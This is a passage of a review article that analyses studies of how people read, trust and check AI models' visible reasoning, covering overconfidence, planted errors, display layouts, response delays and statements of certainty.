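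Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most participants rarely sent ChatGPT more than one prompt per question, so they seem to have questioned it very little. In the first experiment, 246 people sent 11,944 messages, but only 3,074 remained after the researchers removed those that largely copied the test questions, or about 0.6 per participant per question.

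In the 2026 experiment, the best evidence of deliberation comes from participants' descriptions of how they used the AI. Of the 183 participants who saw full traces, 38 said they had formed their own answer and then compared it with the AI's reasoning. One had "reasoned through the problem myself" while the AI was still working. Of the 189 who saw summaries, 54 described making the same comparison. Another 65 people who saw full traces and 52 who saw summaries mainly took the AI's answers. Many of the rest used the reasoning as a guide, for example to break a question down. The differences between the two groups are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers did not analyse the answer-only group's descriptions in this way, so we don't know whether seeing reasoning made people more or less likely to form their own answer first.

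### Longer sessions and equal workload

Sessions lasted 8 minutes longer on average with full traces than with answers only, and 16 minutes longer with summaries. Reading probably doesn't explain the extra time, because sessions with full traces should then have been the longest. People who saw reasoning also had to rate, after each question, how useful it was, whether it matched the AI's answer, and how confident they were in that answer. At ten seconds each, these 30 extra ratings would take five minutes, and people could also write comments. The times also include waiting for the AI and filling in questionnaires, and a few people who took long breaks could have raised the averages. The longer sessions are poor evidence that people thought more, and if they did, they did not score higher as a result.

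Participants' workload ratings also leave it unclear whether seeing reasoning made them think harder. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire that averages six ratings. But some of those ratings differed in opposite directions. People who saw summaries rated their frustration at 29 out of 100, compared with 38 for those who saw only answers. They rated physical demand at 39, compared with 27, perhaps because they had more to scroll through and rate. Mental demand and effort, the ratings most relevant to deliberation, were both 3 to 4 points higher with summaries, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

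Participants also rated how much they plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking when they work with AI. People who gave themselves higher ratings overestimated their test scores more, though the correlation was weak (r = 0.18). A user who says they check an AI's reasoning carefully may therefore not be doing so.

### Overestimation and the Brier score

*Overestimation* is the number of questions a person thinks they got right minus the number they actually got right. The full-trace group overestimated by 2.44 questions, significantly more than the answer-only group's 1.74. The summary group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. In an earlier workshop paper, Fernandes and colleagues reported 3.16 for the full-trace group. The figure fell after they excluded ten more people, some of whom had given impossible answers, such as claiming more than ten questions right.

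The groups gave almost the same estimates of their own scores, but the full-trace group got fewer questions right, so it overestimated by more. Its members seem not to have noticed that they were doing worse. Their average confidence in each answer was 81 out of 100, the same as in the answer-only group.

In the second experiment of *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, participants overestimated their scores by about as much without ChatGPT (3.9 questions out of 20) as with it (3.8). Most of the overestimation in the newer experiment may therefore be unrelated to visible reasoning.

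The Brier score uses the confidence ratings for individual answers. It treats each rating as a forecast that the answer is right and measures how far off the forecast was:

- Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose someone is 80 per cent confident in each of ten answers and gets six right. Each right answer adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each wrong one adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the average is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28. Someone who was 50 per cent confident every time would score 0.25, whichever answers were right. All three groups had average scores worse than 0.25.

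The full-trace group had the worst Brier score, but this too is mostly because it got fewer answers right. If people were always 80 per cent confident, a fall from 6.18 right answers to 5.46 would raise the score from 0.27 to 0.31. The actual rise, from 0.289 to 0.342, was only slightly larger.

Reasoning did not seem to help people recognise which of their own answers were doubtful. If it had, their confidence would have differed more between right and wrong answers. People were slightly more confident when they were right, by 6.5 points with answers only, 4.7 with full traces and 6.2 with summaries, and the differences between the groups were not significant.

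### Did fluent reasoning make people overconfident?

Fernandes and colleagues attribute the overestimation to processing fluency. On their account, a coherent trace makes the interaction feel good, and users mistake that feeling for a sign that they are doing well. They then have less reason to check the trace, because it already seems to make sense.

The researchers tested part of this account with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect could run through an intermediate step, in this case trust in the AI or enjoyment of using it. Both kinds of reasoning raised enjoyment by 0.45 standard deviations. Among people with the same level of trust, those whose enjoyment was one standard deviation higher overestimated by 0.15 standard deviations more. Multiplying the two gives an estimated effect through enjoyment of 0.07 standard deviations, or about 0.14 of a question. Trust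 no longer significantly predicted overestimation once the analysis accounted for enjoyment.

Even if enjoyment caused overestimation, it would explain only about a fifth of the extra 0.7 questions by which the full-trace group overestimated their scores. Summaries did not significantly increase overestimation. The analysis can't establish that enjoyment caused overestimation, because the researchers randomly assigned displays but not enjoyment, and participants rated their enjoyment after estimating their scores. Some may have enjoyed the session more because they thought they had done well. Some people may also give high ratings to everything, including their own performance. Trust and enjoyment were closely correlated (r = 0.65), so their effects are difficult to separate.

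Enjoyment is also a doubtful measure of fluency. For enjoyment, participants rated how interesting, exciting and novel the AI was, not how easy its text was to read. The questionnaire also covered clarity and ease of use, which seem closer to fluency, but the researchers left those ratings out of the mediation analysis. Summaries did not score significantly higher on those ratings than answers alone. Nineteen people in the full-trace group found the traces a burden, and one called the responses "so incredibly long".

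In the workshop paper, Fernandes and colleagues had suggested two other explanations. Full traces might overload readers, leaving them less able to evaluate the answer, although the workload ratings later gave little support to this idea. Alternatively, the traces might anchor readers, drawing them towards the AI's conclusion before they pressed the button, and the later experiment does not rule this out.

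### Two models and a button

The full-trace group may have scored lower because it used a different model, rather than because it saw the full trace. The answer-only and summary groups used OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 gives only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers took the full traces from gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. They kept only questions on which the two models did equally well, but acknowledge that the models may still have differed in style and in the kinds of errors they made. Participants could also ask follow-up questions, and the smaller model may have given worse replies.

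The button was another difference. The researchers argue that it should have encouraged people to think for themselves, and that full traces lowered scores despite it. But people who didn't press it had to work out the AI's choice from a long trace, and some may have misread it. Participants hardly mentioned the button in their comments, so its effect is unclear. A fairer test would use one model and show its answer in the same way to every group.

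The comparison between summaries and answers alone is much easier to interpret, because both groups used GPT-5 and saw its answer without pressing a button. The 95 per cent interval for the effect of summaries runs from about 0.4 fewer right answers to 0.2 more, so summaries are unlikely to have helped much. They raised trust by 0.22 points on the five-point scale. The summary group also had to rate the reasoning after every question, which should have encouraged them to examine it, but they scored no higher.

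### How readers rate raw traces and summaries

Readers in another study found summaries much clearer than raw traces. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, showed 100 people five worked examples each. Each example had a few facts about a person, a question about which events happened at the same time, an AI's answer, and some reasoning. A quarter of the participants saw each kind of reasoning: raw traces from DeepSeek R1, summaries of those traces, post-hoc explanations, or correct steps that a program had written by picking out the relevant facts.

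| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Raw trace | Summary | Post-hoc explanation | Program's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I could follow each step" | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| "No major gaps or missing steps" | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Readers saw fewer gaps in the summaries than in the raw traces, even though a summary of under 100 words must leave out more. They probably judged completeness by how smoothly the text read, since they couldn't know what the summaries had omitted. A user who relies on that impression could easily overlook a missing step.

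The workload figures are less certain. Bhambri and colleagues found significantly more frustration with raw traces than with summaries, but the difference in mental demand fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). That p-value is hard to reconcile with a gap of 1.8 points on a five-point scale. The paper also reports the ratings as medians, though values such as 4.65 look more like means.

Fernandes and colleagues, by contrast, found that people rated full traces and summaries about equally for workload and enjoyment. The tasks may explain the difference. A reader can see almost at once whether two events in a short list overlap, so a long trace only gets in the way. LSAT questions are hard, and their difficulty may outweigh the effort of reading the AI's reasoning. The two studies also used traces from different models.

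Bhambri and colleagues also trained four smaller models on the different texts. Three were most accurate after training on the raw traces, which readers had found least clear. The study does not show that clearer texts help people check the answer, because participants rated the reasoning but did not have to look for mistakes in it.

People may not prefer the reasoning formats that best help them find errors. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats with 50 people. Participants preferred reasoning that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding mistakes in simpler step-by-step traces.

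## Finding planted errors in a model's reasoning

People who accept a wrong answer after seeing the reasoning may have skipped the reasoning, read it and missed the error, or looked for an error that the text didn't show. The experiments on exam problems and law school questions can't tell these cases apart, because the researchers didn't ask readers to find where the reasoning went wrong. Other researchers plant an error of a known kind in otherwise sound reasoning and ask readers whether they see one. Their results show which errors people can find when they look, and which ways of displaying the reasoning make the search easier.

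### When checking is worth the effort

Research on AI advice can help predict when readers will find errors. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefits, and check only when it seems worthwhile. If so, someone who accepts a wrong answer may have made a sensible decision about how to use their time.

One way to write the idea is as an inequality. Checking pays if:

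- p × q × L > C

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, q is the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and C is the value of the time and effort the check takes. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, a check catches eight mistakes in ten, and accepting a wrong answer costs £5. The check is then worth 40 pence on average, so someone who values their time at £12 an hour gains from it only if it takes less than two minutes.

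Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone, because an explanation is useful only if it lets the person verify the answer. If an explanation gives the person nothing to verify, q in the inequality is near zero, and checking is pointless however little effort it takes. Lim and colleagues use both arguments to explain why the layout of reasoning might matter.

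Visible reasoning encourages checking if it lowers C or raises q, and discourages checking if it lowers the reader's estimate of p.

### Moral verdicts with faulty reasoning

Park and colleagues planted errors in reasoning about right and wrong. They took 400 scenarios from a dataset used to test AI models' moral judgement. Each scenario has a picture, a short text, and a label that records whether most annotators found the conduct acceptable. For each scenario, the researchers prepared one verdict that matched the label and one that didn't, both with step-by-step reasoning. Each of 800 online workers in the United States judged one of the resulting 800 items.

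An OpenAI model, GPT-4V, wrote sound reasoning for every verdict, and two people checked it. The researchers left some of the reasoning clean and damaged the rest in one of three ways:

- Omission: they removed a sentence on which the verdict depended and smoothed over the gap.
- Contradiction: they rewrote a sentence so that it clashed with an earlier one.
- Invention: they added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the text. Researchers usually call this a hallucination.

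Suppose a picture shows a man cutting the lock off a bicycle. In the clean reasoning, the bicycle belongs to his neighbour, he hasn't asked to use it, and taking it is therefore wrong. An omission would drop the sentence about the neighbour. A contradiction would be a later statement that the bicycle is the man's own, and an invention might add a crying child who isn't in the picture.

Participants first said whether they saw an error in the reasoning. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system's judgement on similar questions. The d′ column gives sensitivity, calculated here from the shares of people who reported an error in flawed reasoning and in clean reasoning.

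| Reasoning | Reported an error | d′ | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invention | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About two thirds of readers reported an error when the reasoning contained a contradiction or made-up information, but only two fifths did when a step was missing. Contradictions and made-up information also lowered agreement and trust far more than missing steps did. Accidental contradictions had a similar effect on agreement in the experiments with factual questions.

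This pattern fits Fok and Weld's argument. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by comparing a sentence with the picture. To find an omission, the reader has to reconstruct the reasoning and notice that a premise is missing.

Another possible reason, according to Park and colleagues, is that readers think a missing step is too obvious to state. For example, anyone who sees a man cutting a bicycle lock will probably assume the bicycle isn't his. A reader who fills the gap this way has understood the argument, so it seems harsh to count the answer as a failure to check.

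AI models found omissions hard to detect too. Six models given the same task detected between 30 and 68 per cent of omissions, compared with 70 to 94 per cent of contradictions. The wording of the request made a large difference. An AI judge found 31 per cent of omissions when given the general question that the human participants saw. When given definitions of the three error types, it found 79 per cent, with no more false alarms on clean reasoning. When told to look for missing premises, it found 90 per cent but also reported errors in half of the clean texts. Definitions might help human readers too, but the researchers didn't test this.

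Omissions matter because they are common. Park and colleagues found more omissions than contradictions or inventions in the six models' unedited reasoning, though they used an AI judge for most of the counting.

### Did people miss errors because they agreed with the verdict?

People who agreed with the verdict also tended to trust the system (r = 0.82). People who reported an error tended to agree less (r = −0.29) and to trust less (r = −0.45). The strong link between agreement and trust is unsurprising, because participants had only one judgement from the system on which to base their trust.

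The weaker correlations could arise in several ways. People may stop examining the argument for a verdict they like, they may accept a verdict because they missed the error, or they may report an error as a way of objecting to a verdict they dislike. Park and colleagues conclude that users often overlook flaws when they agree with the outcome, but elsewhere they state that their findings do not show that agreement makes users pay less attention.

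A table in their appendix helps separate these explanations. The researchers chose which verdict each person saw, so they could change how many people agreed with it. On clean reasoning, average agreement was 5.86 when the verdict matched the label and 2.54 when it didn't. If agreement reduces scrutiny, people should have been worse at telling flawed reasoning from clean reasoning when they saw the verdict most people agreed with.

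| Reasoning | Reported an error, verdict matched label | Reported an error, verdict didn't match | d′, matched | d′, didn't match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | | |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 1.88 | 1.53 |
| Invention | 51% | 78% | 1.78 | 1.39 |

When the verdict matched the label, people reported fewer errors both in reasoning with planted errors and in clean reasoning. They were, if anything, better at telling the two apart. An unwelcome verdict therefore seems to have made people more willing to report an error without making them better at finding one.

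The difference in sensitivity is uncertain. With about 100 people in each cell, the 4 per cent is only about four people, and a few more would have changed the result noticeably. The difference for omissions is roughly two standard errors, and the others are smaller. Some of the apparent false alarms may also have been fair objections. The researchers had checked the clean reasoning for the three kinds of error, but an argument for a verdict that most people reject may have other weaknesses, such as giving too much weight to a minor consideration.

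Participants didn't have to say where the error was, so some who reported one in a contradictory text may have missed the contradiction and simply rejected the conclusion. The 82 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how many people found the planted error.

Park and colleagues also compared people who reported an error in flawed reasoning with people who didn't. Those who reported one gave lower ratings for agreement (3.30, against 4.08) and trust (1.99, against 3.12). The researchers note that people who missed the error rated the verdict about as highly as people who saw clean reasoning. This suggests that an unnoticed error doesn't reduce reliance. But the verdict complicates the comparison, because people who saw a popular verdict were more likely to agree and less likely to report an error.

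If agreement depended only on which verdict people saw, a rough calculation with equal numbers in each condition puts average agreement at about 3.39 for people who reported an error and 3.96 for the others. That gap of 0.57 is nearly three quarters of the actual gap of 0.78. The same calculation for trust gives a gap of 0.39, only about a third of the actual 1.13. Noticing an error therefore seems to be linked more to lower trust in the system than to a change of mind about the verdict. This makes sense for moral questions, where a person can reject an argument and still accept its conclusion.

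Some people may also have felt obliged to give a low trust rating because they had just reported an error. The planted errors give better evidence that errors reduce agreement, because readers' opinions can't have determined which texts contained them. Contradictions lowered average agreement by 0.7 points compared with clean reasoning.

Omissions led to misplaced reliance most often. In 27.5 per cent of omission cases, the participant missed the error and also gave a rating of 5 or more for agreement or trust, compared with 14.5 per cent for contradictions and 13.0 per cent for inventions. (The appendix gives 42 and 35 per cent for omissions under the two kinds of verdict, which is inconsistent with 27.5 per cent overall.) Going by the first figures, omissions led to more misplaced reliance because more people missed them. People who missed an omission were no more likely to rely on the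 system than people who missed a contradiction (45 per cent against 47).

### Confident wording and error reports

The researchers also varied how certain the reasoning sounded. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", neutral ones used "likely" and "suggests", and confident ones used phrases such as "without doubt". The versions differed in length by only one or two words.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
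|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

A confident tone reduced the share of people who reported an error (p < 0.05), while agreement and trust hardly changed. Other experiments, by contrast, have found that answers that sound certain raise trust.

Park and colleagues describe the result as a drop in error detection, but their overall percentages appear to include clean reasoning. Those percentages average 46 per cent, which is closer to the average for all the texts (48 per cent) than to the average for the three kinds of flawed reasoning alone (58 per cent). Some of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms. The effect was largest for omissions, which suggests that readers did miss some real errors, but the overall percentages don't separate a reduced ability to spot errors from a reluctance to report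 them.

Confident wording did not increase people's trust in the answers. This counts against the cost-benefit account, in which people check a confidently worded answer less because it seems more likely to be right. Perhaps the hedges themselves gave readers something to object to. A reader who sees that the man in the picture "might" be cutting a lock, when he plainly is, could call that a factual error.

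### Six layouts for the same solution

Moral questions are hard to use for testing whether readers notice errors, because readers may disagree about what counts as one. Lim and colleagues instead used arithmetic, logic and factual questions with definite answers, and asked readers to point to the faulty step. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved each problem in six ways, and the researchers kept only the problems it got right every time. They then planted a single wrong calculation or false premise in some of the solutions.

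The layouts came from methods that developers had invented to improve models' answers:

- Direct reply: the model answers without any request for steps.
- Plain steps: the model thinks step by step.
- Repeated attempts: the model solves the problem five times, and the majority answer wins.
- Plan and solution: the model writes a plan and then carries it out.
- Sub-questions: the model breaks the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order.
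- Template: the model picks a general method for that type of problem and applies it.

The researchers report that when solutions were laid out in plain steps, readers located 95.5 per cent of errors and wrongly flagged errors in 7.7 per cent of correct solutions. The counts behind these percentages show more clearly how much evidence there is.

| Layout | Reported an error when there was one | Picked the right step | False alarms | Voted most helpful |
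|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reply | 25 of 26 | 15 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 21 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Repeated attempts | 43 of 46 | 30 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Plan and solution | 23 of 24 | 12 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Sub-questions | 24 of 26 | 19 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

The 95.5 per cent figure is 21 out of 22, because it leaves out two readers who saw a planted error in plain steps and didn't report it. With them included, readers located 21 of 24 errors, or 88 per cent, which is still the best result. Readers located 12 of 24 in the planned layout, and the gap between that and plain steps is probably more than chance (p is about 0.01, though this is one comparison among many). The gap between plain steps and sub-questions could easily be chance. So could the differences in false alarms, since two mistakes against five is a difference of three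 readers.

Almost everyone noticed that something was wrong, whatever the layout. The design may have made this easy, because each person judged the same problem in all six layouts, some with an error and some without. A reader who had seen the correct calculation in one layout could notice a different figure in another. A chatbot user normally sees only one solution and has nothing to compare it with.

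On the factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in the sub-question and template layouts, because they couldn't edit the others cleanly. Readers had the most trouble locating errors in the template layout, but the kind of question may be part of the reason.

All 50 participants were students recruited through announcements in the lead researcher's courses. Another 14 began the study but did not finish, or finished too late to count. Students who volunteer for their teacher's experiment on AI reasoning are likely to be more patient and more technical than most chatbot users, so they may have found more errors than the general public would.

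The students slightly preferred the planned layout, which got two more votes than plain steps. Sixteen people said plain steps made errors easiest to detect, more than chose any other layout. But 16 said sub-questions best helped them evaluate a solution critically, while only six chose plain steps. The planned and sub-question layouts gave people the most confidence when deciding whether to trust the reasoning.

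Ease of reading doesn't fully explain how well people located errors. Readers rated plain steps easiest to understand, at 4.12 out of 5, and sub-questions second hardest, at 3.28, yet they still located errors well in sub-questions. Sub-questions may take more effort to read but less to check, because each small answer can be checked separately. A plan followed by its execution goes through the same steps twice, so readers may have noticed the problem but picked the wrong place. If these explanations are right, the relevant effort in Vasconcelos and colleagues' account is the effort of testing a step, which can be low even when the text is tiresome to read.

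On a separate problem without planted errors, participants rated how likely they would be to verify the reasoning before using it for a real decision, from 1 ("definitely") to 5 (would not). The direct reply, for which the model was not asked to reason, scored 1.84, and the other layouts scored between 2.30 and 2.64. People therefore felt the strongest need to check the direct reply. They might be right, since a reader who has already followed the steps has less left to verify. But these are stated intentions, and the study did not test whether anyone would act on them.

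### Three ways to step through a solution

A display can also let readers move through the reasoning instead of scrolling down a page. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested three such displays against ordinary text with 125 undergraduates at two American universities. The problems were school arithmetic. One asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The floor is 60 by 120 inches, or 5 by 10 feet, so its area is 50 square feet. The planted error might be a missing conversion from inches to feet or a wrong number of tiles.

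Each student used one display throughout:

- Plain text: the problem, the steps and the answer in paragraphs.
- Highlighted steps: one step at a time, with matching colours for the same quantity wherever it appears.
- Program: each step as a line of simple code, with the current value of every quantity alongside.
- Graph: the quantities as boxes, with arrows that show how each one follows from the others.

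The three interactive displays kept the problem and a list of its key numbers in view next to the steps. Students judged ten solutions as right or wrong, and named the faulty step if they thought there was one.

| Display | Judged correctly | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
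| Program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students were more accurate on both measures with each of the three interactive displays than with plain text. They did best with the graph, though they were not significantly better at judging whether solutions were right with it than with the other two displays.

The percentages of correct judgements are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90 per cent, higher than any group's average. A display that only made students more suspicious would also have raised the score, and one correct solution per student is too few to measure false alarms. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and say they wanted to cover nine types of error without tiring people.

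The share of faulty steps that students located is better evidence, since a suspicious student who hadn't found the error would rarely name the right step. The graph raised that share by 19 points over plain text. Students who used plain text also seem to have sensed errors they couldn't locate.

Students located more errors with the interactive displays without spending more time. No two displays differed significantly in time, and times varied widely within each group. The paper reports a significant overall difference in time, but it gives the same test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for time, correct judgements and located errors. Three different measures are unlikely to produce identical results, so at least two of these figures are probably copying mistakes.

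These results fit the cost-benefit account well. The colours, the arrows and the list of key numbers all made it easier to trace a figure back to the problem, and students found more errors in the same amount of time. The experiment can't show which feature helped, because the interactive displays shared several of them. The list of key numbers might have worked just as well above plain text.

The setting also favoured checking. The problems were for children, and every participant had taken at least one mathematics course beyond high school, so the students could have solved them unaided. They knew their task was to find errors, and after a few solutions they had good reason to expect another one. In the inequality, p was about 0.9 and q was high. For the people who judged entrance exam problems they couldn't solve, q was much lower, and a clearer layout would not have taught them the mathematics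 they needed.

### Diagrams of a long trace

The solutions in these experiments had only a handful of steps. Felder and colleagues' system, RETRACE, handles raw traces from DeepSeek R1, which are much longer. A second model divides each trace into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it, and writes a short summary of each phase. Readers can view the phases as blocks or along a timeline, and can click through to the original text.

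The 18 participants each used both diagrams and the raw text, with a different problem each time. In one problem, a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. About 65 per cent of DeepSeek R1's steps on that problem were checking and refining its work. When participants estimated this kind of share from the raw text, their median error was 14.6 percentage points. With the diagrams it was only 0.3 points, because the diagrams displayed the figure.

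Understanding the trace better didn't help people judge the answer. Seventeen of the 18 participants judged it correctly with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were so easy that there was almost no room for improvement. People can add 48 and 24 without reading a trace, and Vasconcelos and colleagues' account predicts that they will choose the approach that takes less effort. The researchers planted no errors, so the experiment can't show whether the diagrams would help when the trace contains a mistake that readers would struggle to find by themselves.

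In their comments, some participants said they felt more doubtful after seeing how often the model hesitated and rechecked its work. Most of the others trusted the answer more because they understood how the model had reached it. Both reactions are reasonable when the answer is right. If the answer were wrong, the added trust could be harmful, since a clear overview of a faulty argument may be as reassuring as one of a sound argument.

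### Making the reader take part

In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) let users change the model's reasoning before seeing its final answer. Their prototype, Hippo, displays a DeepSeek R1 trace as a tree of topics. When the model makes an assumption about the user's circumstances, Hippo pauses and prompts the user to clarify. Users can also edit or delete parts of the tree or add new ones, and the model then writes its answer from the revised reasoning.

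Sixteen people used Hippo for one everyday dilemma and an ordinary text display, which they could also edit, for another. One dilemma was whether to confront a friend who often stays over and eats your food without asking. Such questions have no right answer, so the researchers asked people to rate the process on scales from 1 to 7. People rated their awareness of the assumptions in the reasoning higher with Hippo than with plain text (6.25 versus 4.69, p = 0.012), and also their sense of control (5.75 versus 4.19, p = 0.003).

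These ratings suggest that people engaged more with the reasoning when they used Hippo, and their behavior supports this. Everyone answered Hippo's questions and added to or regenerated parts of the tree. With the text display, only four people typed in their own experiences or opinions, and one said they knew they could edit the text but didn't know where to start. Asking a specific question at the right moment seems to make it easier for people to take part.

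Greater engagement didn't reliably make people more careful with the final answer. Average caution was 4.31 with Hippo and 3.56 with plain text, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.267). Seven people became more cautious, seven became less cautious and two didn't change. One who became less cautious said they had spent more time on the reasoning and so trusted the answer to reflect their feedback. That trust may be justified when the user has corrected the model's assumptions, but it is riskier when the answer depends on facts the user hasn't checked. Pang and colleagues report that Hippo helped people identify and interrupt erroneous output, but they didn't plant or count errors, so that claim rests on observation and interviews.

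Before the experiment, the researchers asked the 16 participants, all of whom used chatbots more than once a week, how often they looked at a model's reasoning in their usual work. Two never reviewed it, and nine reviewed it no more than three times in ten. Only three reviewed it most of the time or always. The sample is small and informal, but it suggests that many users seldom look at the reasoning, so a better layout could seldom help them find an error.

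## Response delays, words of certainty and "thinking" messages

Users who never open a model's reasoning still see signs that the model is working. They wait for the reply, often with a "Thinking" label on screen, and the reply may include a sentence about how sure the model is. These signs give users nothing to check, but a pause might still lead them to think more, for example by giving them time to guess the answer. Or they might assume the model has thought more.

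### Waits of 2, 9 and 20 seconds

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, studied response delays on their own. They had 240 people in the United States do three short tasks with GPT-4o. About half did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan for a school collaboration platform. The rest did advice tasks, such as improving a hasty reply to a friend who wants to leave marketing and become an artist. Each participant waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for every reply and saw only a pulsing cursor while waiting.

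At the end, participants rated the AI's responses from 1 to 7 on seven qualities. Average thoughtfulness was 5.76 with a 2-second wait, 6.09 with 9 seconds and 6.11 with 20 seconds. The 2-second rating was significantly lower than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. For usefulness, only the difference between 2 seconds (6.19) and 9 seconds (6.44) was significant. Delay had no significant effect on the other five ratings, which included clarity and trust.

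Both effects are small, and the evidence for usefulness is weak. With seven ratings to test, one may look significant by chance. A simple correction for this lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.007. The effect on thoughtfulness only just meets that threshold (p = 0.007), and the effect on usefulness does not (p = 0.028). The researchers also excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20 per cent longer than intended. That rule allowed an overrun of 4 seconds in the 20-second group but only 0.4 seconds in the 2-second group, so it may have removed different kinds of people from each group.

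GPT-4o wrote a new reply to each request, so the texts varied, though random assignment should have kept their average quality similar across the delays. New York University's student newspaper, WSN, wrongly reported that the answers were identical whatever the delay.

### More credit for the AI, but no sign of more effort

The length of the delay made no significant difference to how many new prompts people sent, and they copied and pasted text about as often at each delay. They sent about 6.2 new prompts on average in creative tasks and 5.1 in advice tasks. At that rate, people in the 20-second group spent nearly two minutes waiting, compared with 11 seconds in the 2-second group, but the groups did not report significantly different levels of effort or mental demand.

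These measures could easily miss extra thought. Someone who spent 20 seconds sketching an answer and then compared it with the AI's might leave the same log as someone who spent the time staring at the cursor. The tasks also had no single right answer, and the researchers planted no errors, so the experiment can't show whether waiting made people better at spotting bad responses.

The researchers asked the 140 people who had noticed a delay how it affected their use of the AI and their view of its responses. Sixty-three described little or no effect, and 43 took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating. Only five, all in the 9-second group, described using the time productively, for example to reread the instructions or plan the next prompt. Another 12 changed how they worked with the AI, and some of them put more into each prompt to avoid waiting again, which takes some effort but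 doesn't involve scrutinizing the answer. More people may have used the wait to think without mentioning it, but the comments suggest that people more often believed the AI was thinking than thought more themselves.

In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (2020), Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans found across seven studies with 1,928 participants that people judged an algorithm's predictions less accurate, and relied on them less, when they came slowly. People judged predictions from humans more accurate when they came slowly. They may judge a chatbot's pauses more as they would a person's, because it replies in conversation. Even so, about one in seven of those who noticed a delay in Tan and colleagues' experiment suspected a technical problem, such as a poor connection.

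### "I feel very certain"

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested statements of certainty with 68 people who checked facts with a chatbot. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The chatbot correctly answered no, and gave either sound reasoning or flawed reasoning that placed Miami first in California and then on the Atlantic. The reasoning ended with a statement of certainty, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question," a statement of doubt, or neither.

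Each participant answered six questions, one for each combination of reasoning (sound or flawed) and the three endings. After each question, they accepted or rejected the chatbot's answer and rated their trust in it and their confidence in their own decision.

| | Accepted the answer | Trust in the answer, 1 to 5 | Confidence in own decision, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 96% | 4.14 | 5.96 |
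| No statement | 91% | 3.97 | 5.59 |
| Uncertain | 84% | 3.75 | 5.31 |
| Sound reasoning | 94% | 4.09 | 5.77 |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% | 3.81 | 5.47 |

The paper gives no standardised effect sizes, but they can be estimated from its averages and standard deviations. Compared with uncertain statements, certain ones raised trust by 0.38 standard deviations and confidence by 0.45. Sound reasoning raised them by 0.27 and 0.21 compared with flawed reasoning. One sentence without evidence therefore affected people at least as much as a mistake in the argument. On the moral verdicts, by contrast, a confident tone made people report fewer errors but didn't raise their trust. This may be because a separate statement about certainty is harder to overlook than a few confident words within the reasoning.

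The chatbot's answer about Miami was right in every version. If the same was true of the other questions, every rejection was a mistake, and statements of doubt raised the share of mistakes from 9 to 16 per cent. The lower acceptance of uncertain answers is therefore not necessarily a sign of greater care. The 86 per cent acceptance with flawed reasoning also does not show that people missed the flaws, because anyone who knows that Miami is in Florida could notice the error and still accept the answer.

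Many participants wrote that they had used the reasoning to check the answer, and one described "rechecking each step". Others described using it as a cue for how much to trust the answer. One felt more confident after reading the reasoning on topics they knew little about, where they were least able to check it. The researchers had asked directly how seeing the AI's "thinking process" affected people's trust and decisions, which may have encouraged participants to describe themselves as careful readers.

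### Why the result for display format is weak evidence

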